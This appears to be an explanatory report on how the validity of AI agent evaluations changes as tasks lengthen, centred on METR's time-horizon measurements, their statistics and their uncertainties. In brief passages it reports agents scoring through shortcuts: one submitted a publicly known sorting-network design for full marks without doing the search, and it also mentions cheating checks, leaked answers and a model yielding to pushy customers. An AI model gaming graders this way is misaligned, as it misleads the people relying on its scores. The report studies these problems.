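# Validity of AI evaluations as tasks lengthen from single answers to multi-day agent runs

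## The parts of an agent evaluation and what validity means

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a task, and a scoring procedure turns the system's response into a number. A benchmark is a collection of such tasks with a common way of scoring them. Developers use the scores to compare models, and companies use them to decide what to deploy. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose.

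Evaluations of earlier language models (the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) usually involved one question and one answer. Evaluators increasingly test agents, which are language models that software connects to tools so that they can run commands, edit files or browse the web, look at the result and act again. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instructions to the final submission. Some runs take minutes, and a few have lasted more than two weeks.

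An evaluation is valid when its score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. Validity is hard to establish even for a single answer, and it gets harder as runs get longer because more things besides the model's ability can affect the score.

### One question and one software project

The benchmark GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, describes how a model is scored on these questions. The task is the question with its four options. A short template contains the instructions for answering, and the evaluator picks a few settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The model writes some reasoning and a letter, and stops when it has finished or reaches a cap on output length. A few lines of code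 then find the letter and compare it with the answer key. There is almost no environment, and the scaffold, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory, is just the template.

Evaluators still use different templates. Four code libraries that Epoch AI compared word the template differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. The companies that host open models caused more trouble. Some returned empty or truncated answers. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for these questions, and several companies set output limits too low for that.

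The software project comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. In each task, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI help would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it.

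Every part that was missing or trivial for the science question now has to be built, and Epoch AI specifies each one:

- **Task.** The agent gets documentation, example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read.
- **Scaffold.** A simple loop lets the model act, see the result and act again. It offers a command line, a text editor, a tool that checks the code against the visible tests, and a way to submit. When the run outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the scaffold compacts the earlier part.
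- **Environment.** The agent works in a sealed container with no internet access, so it cannot download gotree's public source code.
- **Stopping rule.** On the public leaderboard, an attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days.
- **Grader.** The finished code moves to a separate sandbox, where the original program is absent. Hundreds or thousands of tests compare its output with the original's, character for character. On average 34% of the tests are ones the agent never saw.
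- **Reported score.** A task counts as solved only if every test passes. The leaderboard averages three runs per task.

The harness is the infrastructure that hosts the environment, records the run and calls the grader. Usage varies, though, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "evaluation harness" and the scaffold the "agent harness". The guide also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

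Any one of these parts can decide the result. The best AI-written versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a little-used command for date annotations. Under the strict rule they do not solve the task, although Epoch AI considers them near-perfect. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that models typically pass 90% or more of a program's tests even when they fail to rebuild it. The leading model's solve rate of 56% therefore depends heavily on where the benchmark's designers set the threshold.

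The stopping rule can affect results just as much. Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the MirrorCode task gotree for 14 hours at a cost of $251. Many software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task, and a $10 limit would have ended that run after about 4% of its spending. Another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days, and the leaderboard's seven-day limit would have cut it short. The scaffold also affects results. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Environments can also fail to work. OpenAI reported o3 and o4-mini results on only 477 of those 500 problems because of infrastructure difficulties.

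*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across benchmarks. It distinguishes five stages: fixed question sets, scripted interaction, sandboxes, full containers, and live evaluations with continuing feedback. The stages coexist, and one benchmark may mix several. Each step towards realism adds something the agent can observe or change, which may let it score well without using the ability being tested.

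### Reliability and three kinds of validity

Measurement theory, which grew up around psychological and educational tests, has names for the different ways in which a score can mislead.

**Reliability** is agreement between measurements made under the same conditions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes it from construct validity, which is agreement between a measure and the thing it should capture. A grader that returns the same wrong verdict every time is perfectly reliable but not valid.

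Agents can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task of two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They measured consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate, and averaged over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five. Consistency was low for all the models, including recent ones with much higher accuracy, and outcomes varied even at temperature zero.

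This inconsistency is a property of the agent, but it makes test results depend partly on luck when an evaluator runs each task only once. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is one reason METR launches six runs per task. Where users need success every time, evaluators report pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

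**Construct validity** is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the ability or quality the test is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only about 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured it.

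When an agent evaluation lacks validity, the reason is often that its tests check only part of the work a task requires. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, read the test code of all 25 public integration tasks in the software benchmark APEX-SWE. In one task, the agent must upload a file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check that the agent's script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. In 13 of the 25 tasks, a submission with altered or invented data could pass every test. The fix can be simple. In the upload task, adding one check was enough to fail three doctored scripts that had passed all six tests.

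**Internal validity** is whether the score reflects the capability that the test set out to measure. It overlaps with construct validity, and writers draw the line between them in different places. The emphasis here is on what happened during the run. Shao and colleagues require that the capability remain necessary for success. One of their cases is a task about discovering an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. The best known design is public, and the agent received full marks for submitting it with no sign of any search of its own. The score was therefore evidence of recall rather than the discovery that the task was designed to test.

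Evaluations can also wrongly record a failure. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe a task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. They re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In most of these, the grader had rejected an acceptable result, and in the others the task was broken. They looked only at failures, so they did not measure how many recorded successes were wrong.

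**External validity** is whether the measured capability carries over to real use. For example, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found two models with about the same score on a simulated airline service desk, one of which gave in to pushy customers roughly four times as often. Whether a problem affects internal or external validity depends on what the benchmark is claimed to measure. If a token limit stops an agent halfway through a simulated cyberattack, internal validity suffers when the benchmark is claimed to measure hacking ability in general. If the claim covers only that agent on that budget, the measurement is still valid, and the open question is the external one of whether real attackers would face the same limit.

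### From a score to a claim

It is therefore misleading to call a benchmark valid or invalid as such, because the same score can support one inference better than another. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the general rule that broader inferences have to meet stronger conditions and need more evidence.

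The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided the inference from a score to its use into steps, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For gotree, scoring would roughly mean turning the test results into a verdict. Generalisation would combine that verdict with those for other programs into a statement about how well the agent rebuilds command-line programs of this kind. Extrapolation would turn that statement into a prediction about software projects in a company, and decision would turn the prediction into a choice to hand such a project to the agent. The early steps lead from score to capability, and the later ones from capability to use.

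The model may have seen gotree's source code in training, which would weaken the generalisation. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. Memorisation is therefore probably not the main reason for the results, though it may contribute. The extrapolation looks shakier, because a MirrorCode agent can run the original program at any time to check what its own version should do, and few software teams have a specification that exact.

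*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that even if separate studies support each of two inferences well, the combination may be unsupported, because the second study starts from something other than what the first ended with. For example, a laboratory may test a bare model on supplied legal texts, while a law firm tests a retrieval tool whose drafts its lawyers correct. Both studies concern "legal work", and both may be sound, but the benchmark score adds nothing to the firm's case. This easily happens with agents, because companies seldom deploy them with the scaffold, budget and level of human supervision that the benchmark used.

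### Three meanings of length

"Long" can refer to three quantities. *Human time* is how long a skilled person needs for the task, which for gotree is two to 17 weeks. *Running time* is how long the agent takes, which for gotree was 14 hours. Assuming a forty-hour week, the agent was between six and fifty times as fast as the engineer, and the range is wide only because the human time is uncertain. The *number of steps or tokens* is how many actions the agent takes and how much text it reads and writes, and it largely determines what the run costs.

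Running time, token count and number of steps don't always rise or fall together. An agent that starts a large computation and waits for it can run for hours while using hardly any tokens. A faster host shortens the running time without changing the number of steps. METR does not publish exact running times because they depend so heavily on the host and the set-up.

In research on long tasks, "task length" normally means the time a human needs to complete the task. METR's "time horizon" is the task length, in this sense, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour and rejects the common reading of it as the period an agent can work unattended.

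METR measures a task's length by the serial work it requires, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even though they add up to a thousand hours of human work. A thousand people could take one problem each and finish within the hour. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts can be divided up in the same way. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. A mistake on the first day of debugging may ruin the second day's work, whereas a mistake on one mathematics problem doesn't affect the next. The evaluator also gets less data from a long task, because a thousand-hour task yields a single pass or fail instead of the thousand observations that separate problems would give.

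A task can be long in several ways, and each threatens validity differently. When a task takes people longer, a human comparison is harder to obtain, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent runs for longer, websites and servers have more time to change or break. When it takes more steps, the result depends more on how the scaffold handles memory, and there is a longer record to check. A multi-day run usually has all of these problems.

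| Threat | Single answer | Hour-long run | Multi-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown task length | Rarely matters | Several people can attempt the task against the clock | Timed attempts are scarce; estimates span weeks |
| Chance variation | Averages out over many cheap questions | Calls for several runs per task | Each repeat may cost days and hundreds of dollars |
| Faulty environment | Errors at the model's host | Missing files, broken machines, dead websites | The same, plus changes and outages during the run |
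| Scaffold | Prompt wording, usually a small effect | Choice of tools and prompts can reorder models | The same, plus the handling of memory |
| Budget | Cap on output length | Limits end some runs early | Limits can put a solvable task out of reach |
| Grader | Misread answer | Valid solutions rejected, parts of the work unchecked | More work to check; the pass threshold can decide the result |
| Shortcuts and leaked answers | Answers memorised in training | Also search, files and exposed tests | The same routes, with far more time to find them |
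| Gap to real use | Exam questions resemble little paid work | Realistic actions on small, tidy tasks | Project-sized work, but with unusually exact specifications |

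## Measuring task length by human working time

Most benchmarks can only compare models of roughly similar ability. A test pitched at this year's models is too hard for much older ones, and the next generation may get nearly all of it right. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives this as a reason why researchers could not meaningfully compare systems as far apart as GPT-2, released in 2019, and o1, released in 2024. METR therefore introduced the time horizon, which measures ability as a length of human working time instead of a percentage score. It can keep growing after a percentage score has reached 100, but only while METR has tasks that are long enough and knows how long people need for them. As models have improved, such tasks and reliable human times for them have both become harder to obtain.

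### Timing people

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a suite released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with one to 20 tasks in each.

METR measures the length of a task by paying people to complete it and timing them. These "baseliners" are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's public data, reports that each task typically has about four attempts. METR excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion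 times.

The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits quantities that vary by multiples, and it keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Baseline times vary a lot, so the choice of average affects the measured task length. METR estimates that ordinary averages would increase its task lengths by about 25%.

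METR's time estimates also depend on who does the tasks and which attempts count. The baseliners have never seen the project before, so they need longer than someone who works on it every day. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster than METR's pool. Leaving out failed attempts, however, lowers the estimates. If somebody gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, but the attempt isn't included in METR's average. METR left the failures out because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

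Timing people is expensive. Four attempts at a 30-hour task take 120 hours of professional work, and some may fail and yield no usable time. One of the original paper's main authors has written that METR did the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people both cost so much. METR has no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks, because nobody attempted the task or too few people succeeded. An expert or a METR researcher estimates the length of those tasks instead.

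### From runs to a horizon

METR then has an agent attempt every task, usually six or eight times, and scores each run as a pass or a fail after checking for cheating. The next step is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. For each model, METR assumes that

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The other two quantities, *h* and *β*, belong to the model, and METR estimates them from the runs. The same formula can be written more simply as

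p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The larger the slope *β*, the faster the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate. Solving the formula for *t* gives

horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours with a slope of 1, but about 70 minutes with a slope of 0.6. With the 0.6 slope, the curve predicts success on about 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

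The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. The top and bottom of that curve can't move independently, so a model that gets better at very long tasks may end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which it thinks would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

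The curve also doesn't show when during a long job an agent tends to fail, because each task in the data has just one length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that very different patterns of failure during a run can produce the same curve.

METR estimates *h* and *β* by finding the values that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Tasks from the same family resemble each other and so provide partly redundant evidence, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of a quarter, and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

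The error bars come from a hierarchical bootstrap. METR randomly samples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times (reproducing the published results takes roughly 300,000 fits) and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The range shows how much a horizon might have changed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. It does not account for errors in the human times, which the calculation treats as exact.

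### A shortage of long tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The larger suite changed individual models' horizons considerably. The figures below are 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

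| Model | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55% without any change to the model. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time as its tasks, but it attributes most of the differences in its estimates to the tasks and to chance.

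The added long tasks narrowed the intervals for the most capable models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The improvement lasted roughly until another model overtook Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. To locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and the suite had hardly any longer ones. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

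Running the same tasks more often would not have helped much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous (all passes or all fails) if repeated runs of a task were independent draws from the fitted curve. In fact, 83% are. After an agent has attempted a task a few times, further attempts mostly give the same result, so only new tasks can add much information.

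New long tasks are hard to create, however. In March, Cotra thought METR's evaluation team might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure the best agents through the end of the year. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

### How much depends on the analysis

With so few long tasks, small statistical choices begin to affect the results. In March 2026 METR published an analysis of the size of these effects, focusing on Opus 4.6 because that model's time horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

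A mistake by METR prompted this. Until March 3, when its software searched for the most likely values of *h* and *β*, it also subtracted a penalty proportional to *β*², a common technique called regularization. The penalty made all the curves a little too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks in the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

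Occasional failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The same change nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. To account for those failures, the fitting procedure chooses a flatter curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

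METR tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length. Some gave all models the same slope, some allowed for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, and others smoothed the data instead of fitting a formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also checked how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The version with a single slope for all models predicted these best, so giving each model its own slope seems to add more noise than information.

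The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also good at this type of optimisation problem elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon. That seems right to me whether or not Anthropic's assurance is correct, because five tasks out of 228 should not move a sound estimate by almost five hours.

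The human times are noisy. By comparing people who had done the same task, METR found that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. For estimated lengths, the factor is four. Averaging several people's times helps, but most of the longest tasks have no human attempts to average. The most extreme values in a set of noisy measurements also tend to be exaggerated, so METR's longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than listed, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

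METR tried two corrections. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. For the second correction, SIMEX, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading models, although METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

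Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon. Nearly all the results stay within the published intervals, but this is only modestly reassuring because the intervals are so wide. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of analysis, often a factor of two in either direction.

### Is a longer task a harder task?

All of this assumes that human time is a sensible measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using methods from item-response theory, which researchers developed for educational tests. The theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability together. Here the questions are tasks and the pupils are AI models.

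METR's formula implies that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline that can rise quickly or slowly but never fall. In one of their two versions, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Both new versions predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

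This correction makes little difference for today's models. Most of the improvement is for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, many from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the straight line and the splines nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them into minutes, and after rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's chart may be a good record of how capable models have become, even where its minutes and hours are not quite right.

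The problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no particular reason for the straight line to continue beyond the current range. If there were another flat stretch between, say, one week and one month, a small gain in ability would be enough for a model to cross it, quadrupling its horizon. A straight-line fit would not show anything unusual.

Human working time sometimes predicts AI success poorly. METR found only a weak relationship between the two on video-understanding tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate on it. Even where human time does predict success, horizons vary widely between domains. Those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore applies only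 to tasks like METR's, which are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success.

### Why the trend is sturdier than the horizons

Errors in the human times affect the horizon's growth rate much less than its length. If all of METR's task lengths were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the horizon's doubling time would be the same.

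An error that grows with task length is a bigger problem, though its effect over a long period is still limited. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If METR's length estimates were right for the shortest tasks but drifted gradually to twice the true value for the longest, they would add about one spurious doubling to the 13, and the doubling time would be off by around 8%.

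A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong has checked this in more detail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable:

- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%.
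- Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The second of these adjustments is similar in size to METR's own correction for noise but goes in the opposite direction, since METR's correction suggested that the leading horizons were about 30% too long. It is therefore hard to say even whether the published horizons are too long or too short. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

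The trend is also less certain over short periods. METR wrote in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper, which is about 2.6 doublings, or one every three and a half months. If METR had overestimated the length of only the longest tasks by a factor of two, there would be one fewer doubling, and the doubling time would be closer to six months. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the concern that, because most of the longer tasks have no human times, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent speedup in progress in 2025.

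The published doubling times depend heavily on the start date. From 2019 onwards, horizons doubled about every 196 days. From 2023, they doubled every 131 days on the enlarged suite and every 165 days on the original one. From 2024, the figures are 89 and 109 days respectively. All of these figures show rapid exponential growth. It is plausible that growth has sped up, but the evidence comes from the part of the data where the human times are least reliable.

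### The November 2026 update

METR published its next set of measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse.

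The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them and gives a doubling time for task length of roughly 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, which is close to a working week.

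A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's estimates from its previous suite, which were 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The new tasks therefore show no sign of a slowdown, and agreement between the two suites is better evidence for the trend than either suite alone.

The working-week figure deserves more caution because it is longer than any task in the previous suite. It therefore depends entirely on the new tasks and on how well METR has estimated their length. If the new estimates are about as rough as the old ones, a task METR puts at 40 hours could easily take a skilled person 10 hours or 160.

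## Predicting long-run success from short tasks

Because long tasks are expensive to run, evaluators want to predict success on them from results on short ones. The simplest method treats a long task as a chain of short steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time completes 100 steps in 37% of its attempts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes them in 90%.

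Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the length of task an agent can complete half the time. This is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, or 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore make the tasks an agent can handle ten times longer, so short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

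The same arithmetic makes long-run success difficult to predict from short tasks. On a benchmark of 198 questions, such as GPQA-Diamond, an agent with 99% accuracy makes about two mistakes, and an agent with 99.9% accuracy usually makes none. One or two errors in the answer key would hide the difference, yet the more accurate agent succeeds more than twice as often on a 100-step task.

### A half-life for AI agents

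In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied this idea to METR's data, with human working time in place of steps. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then falls exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h)

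Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day horizon completes Monday's work half the time, but completes both Monday's and Tuesday's work only a quarter of the time. Being able to resume work on Tuesday therefore doesn't give it a two-day horizon.

Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own logistic curve, though it has one adjustable number per model and METR's has two. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

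The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times its 50% horizon. METR originally put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The published figure was about 25 minutes.

A Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail, can account for the difference. It adds a second number, the shape *k*:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

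When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and when *k* is above 1, it rises. The 80% horizon is now 0.322^(1/k) times the 50% horizon, and a *k* of about 0.67 gives GPT-5's 25 minutes. The two versions also make different predictions for much shorter and much longer tasks:

| Prediction for GPT-5 | Constant failure rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.67 |
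|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Chance of completing an eight-hour task | 9% | 20% |

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter *k* below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Typical values were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

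The data don't show which curve is right. METR found that Weibull curves predicted results on unseen task families about as well as most of its logistic curves did. But the two kinds of curve give very different estimates at high reliability. In one of Ord's comparisons, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but considers all 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

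The GPT-5 example is also less reliable than it appears. The 25-minute figure dates from August 2025, when METR's curve fitting still included the mistaken penalty, which generally lowered 80% horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* refits the results from the original suite and gets a slope of 1.11 for GPT-5, which puts the 80% horizon at 29% of the 50% horizon, close to the half-life model's 32%. Much of GPT-5's apparent departure from a constant failure rate may therefore have come from METR's mistake. The mistake can't fully explain such departures, because the same refit on the enlarged suite gives nine of the ten most capable models a slope below 1, which means an 80% horizon less than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

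### Falling failure rates or a mixture of tasks?

METR's curve could reflect a failure rate that falls during a run. But the curve compares different tasks, so it could also have the same shape if every task has a constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. A falling rate would make long runs more likely to succeed, since an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second.

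Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 22 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 35 minutes. The agent would succeed on about 80% of 25-minute tasks and 50% of 137-minute tasks, which matches the published figures for GPT-5. The failure rate is constant within each task and only seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy.

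Repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ in this way. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only one task in 32. The results look similar to the made-up example, in which the agent succeeds on 93% of its attempts at an easy 137-minute task and 7% of its attempts at a hard one of the same length.

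*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that no logistic or Weibull curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. It also shows how repeated runs can help. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at an equally demanding two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. If the rate rises during a task, the agent is more likely to succeed twice at the one-hour task. The comparison still works when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as long and short tasks vary in the same way.

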